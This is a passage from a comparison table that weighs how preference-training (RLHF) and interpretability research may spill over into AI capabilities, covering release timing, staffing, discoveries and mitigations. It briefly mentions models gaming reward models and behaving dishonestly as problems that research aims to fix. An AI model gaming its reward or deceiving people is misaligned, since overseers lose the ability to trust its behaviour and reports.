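| Better training of existing models | RLHF gave companies practice with reinforcement learning on language models. A reward model that can't be gamed would have a much larger effect. | Probes can serve as rewards and find faults in data. Nobody has shown that they last through long training. | Uncertain |
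| Earlier release under safety rules | A fix for dishonest behaviour could release a model that a company is holding back. | A convincing examination could shorten a safety review. | Preference training |
| Safety money and staff that end up serving capabilities | A serious risk, since safe answers and popular answers need much the same work. | A smaller risk, because a team that stops explaining models is easier to notice. | Preference training |
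| Rare but large discoveries | Unlikely now that companies do this work routinely. | Possible, and a record of harmless papers says little about it. | Interpretability |
| Ways to lower the spillover | Delay public release, or choose work that companies neglect. | Share risky findings privately, or choose methods for detecting problems over general theories of networks. | Neither |
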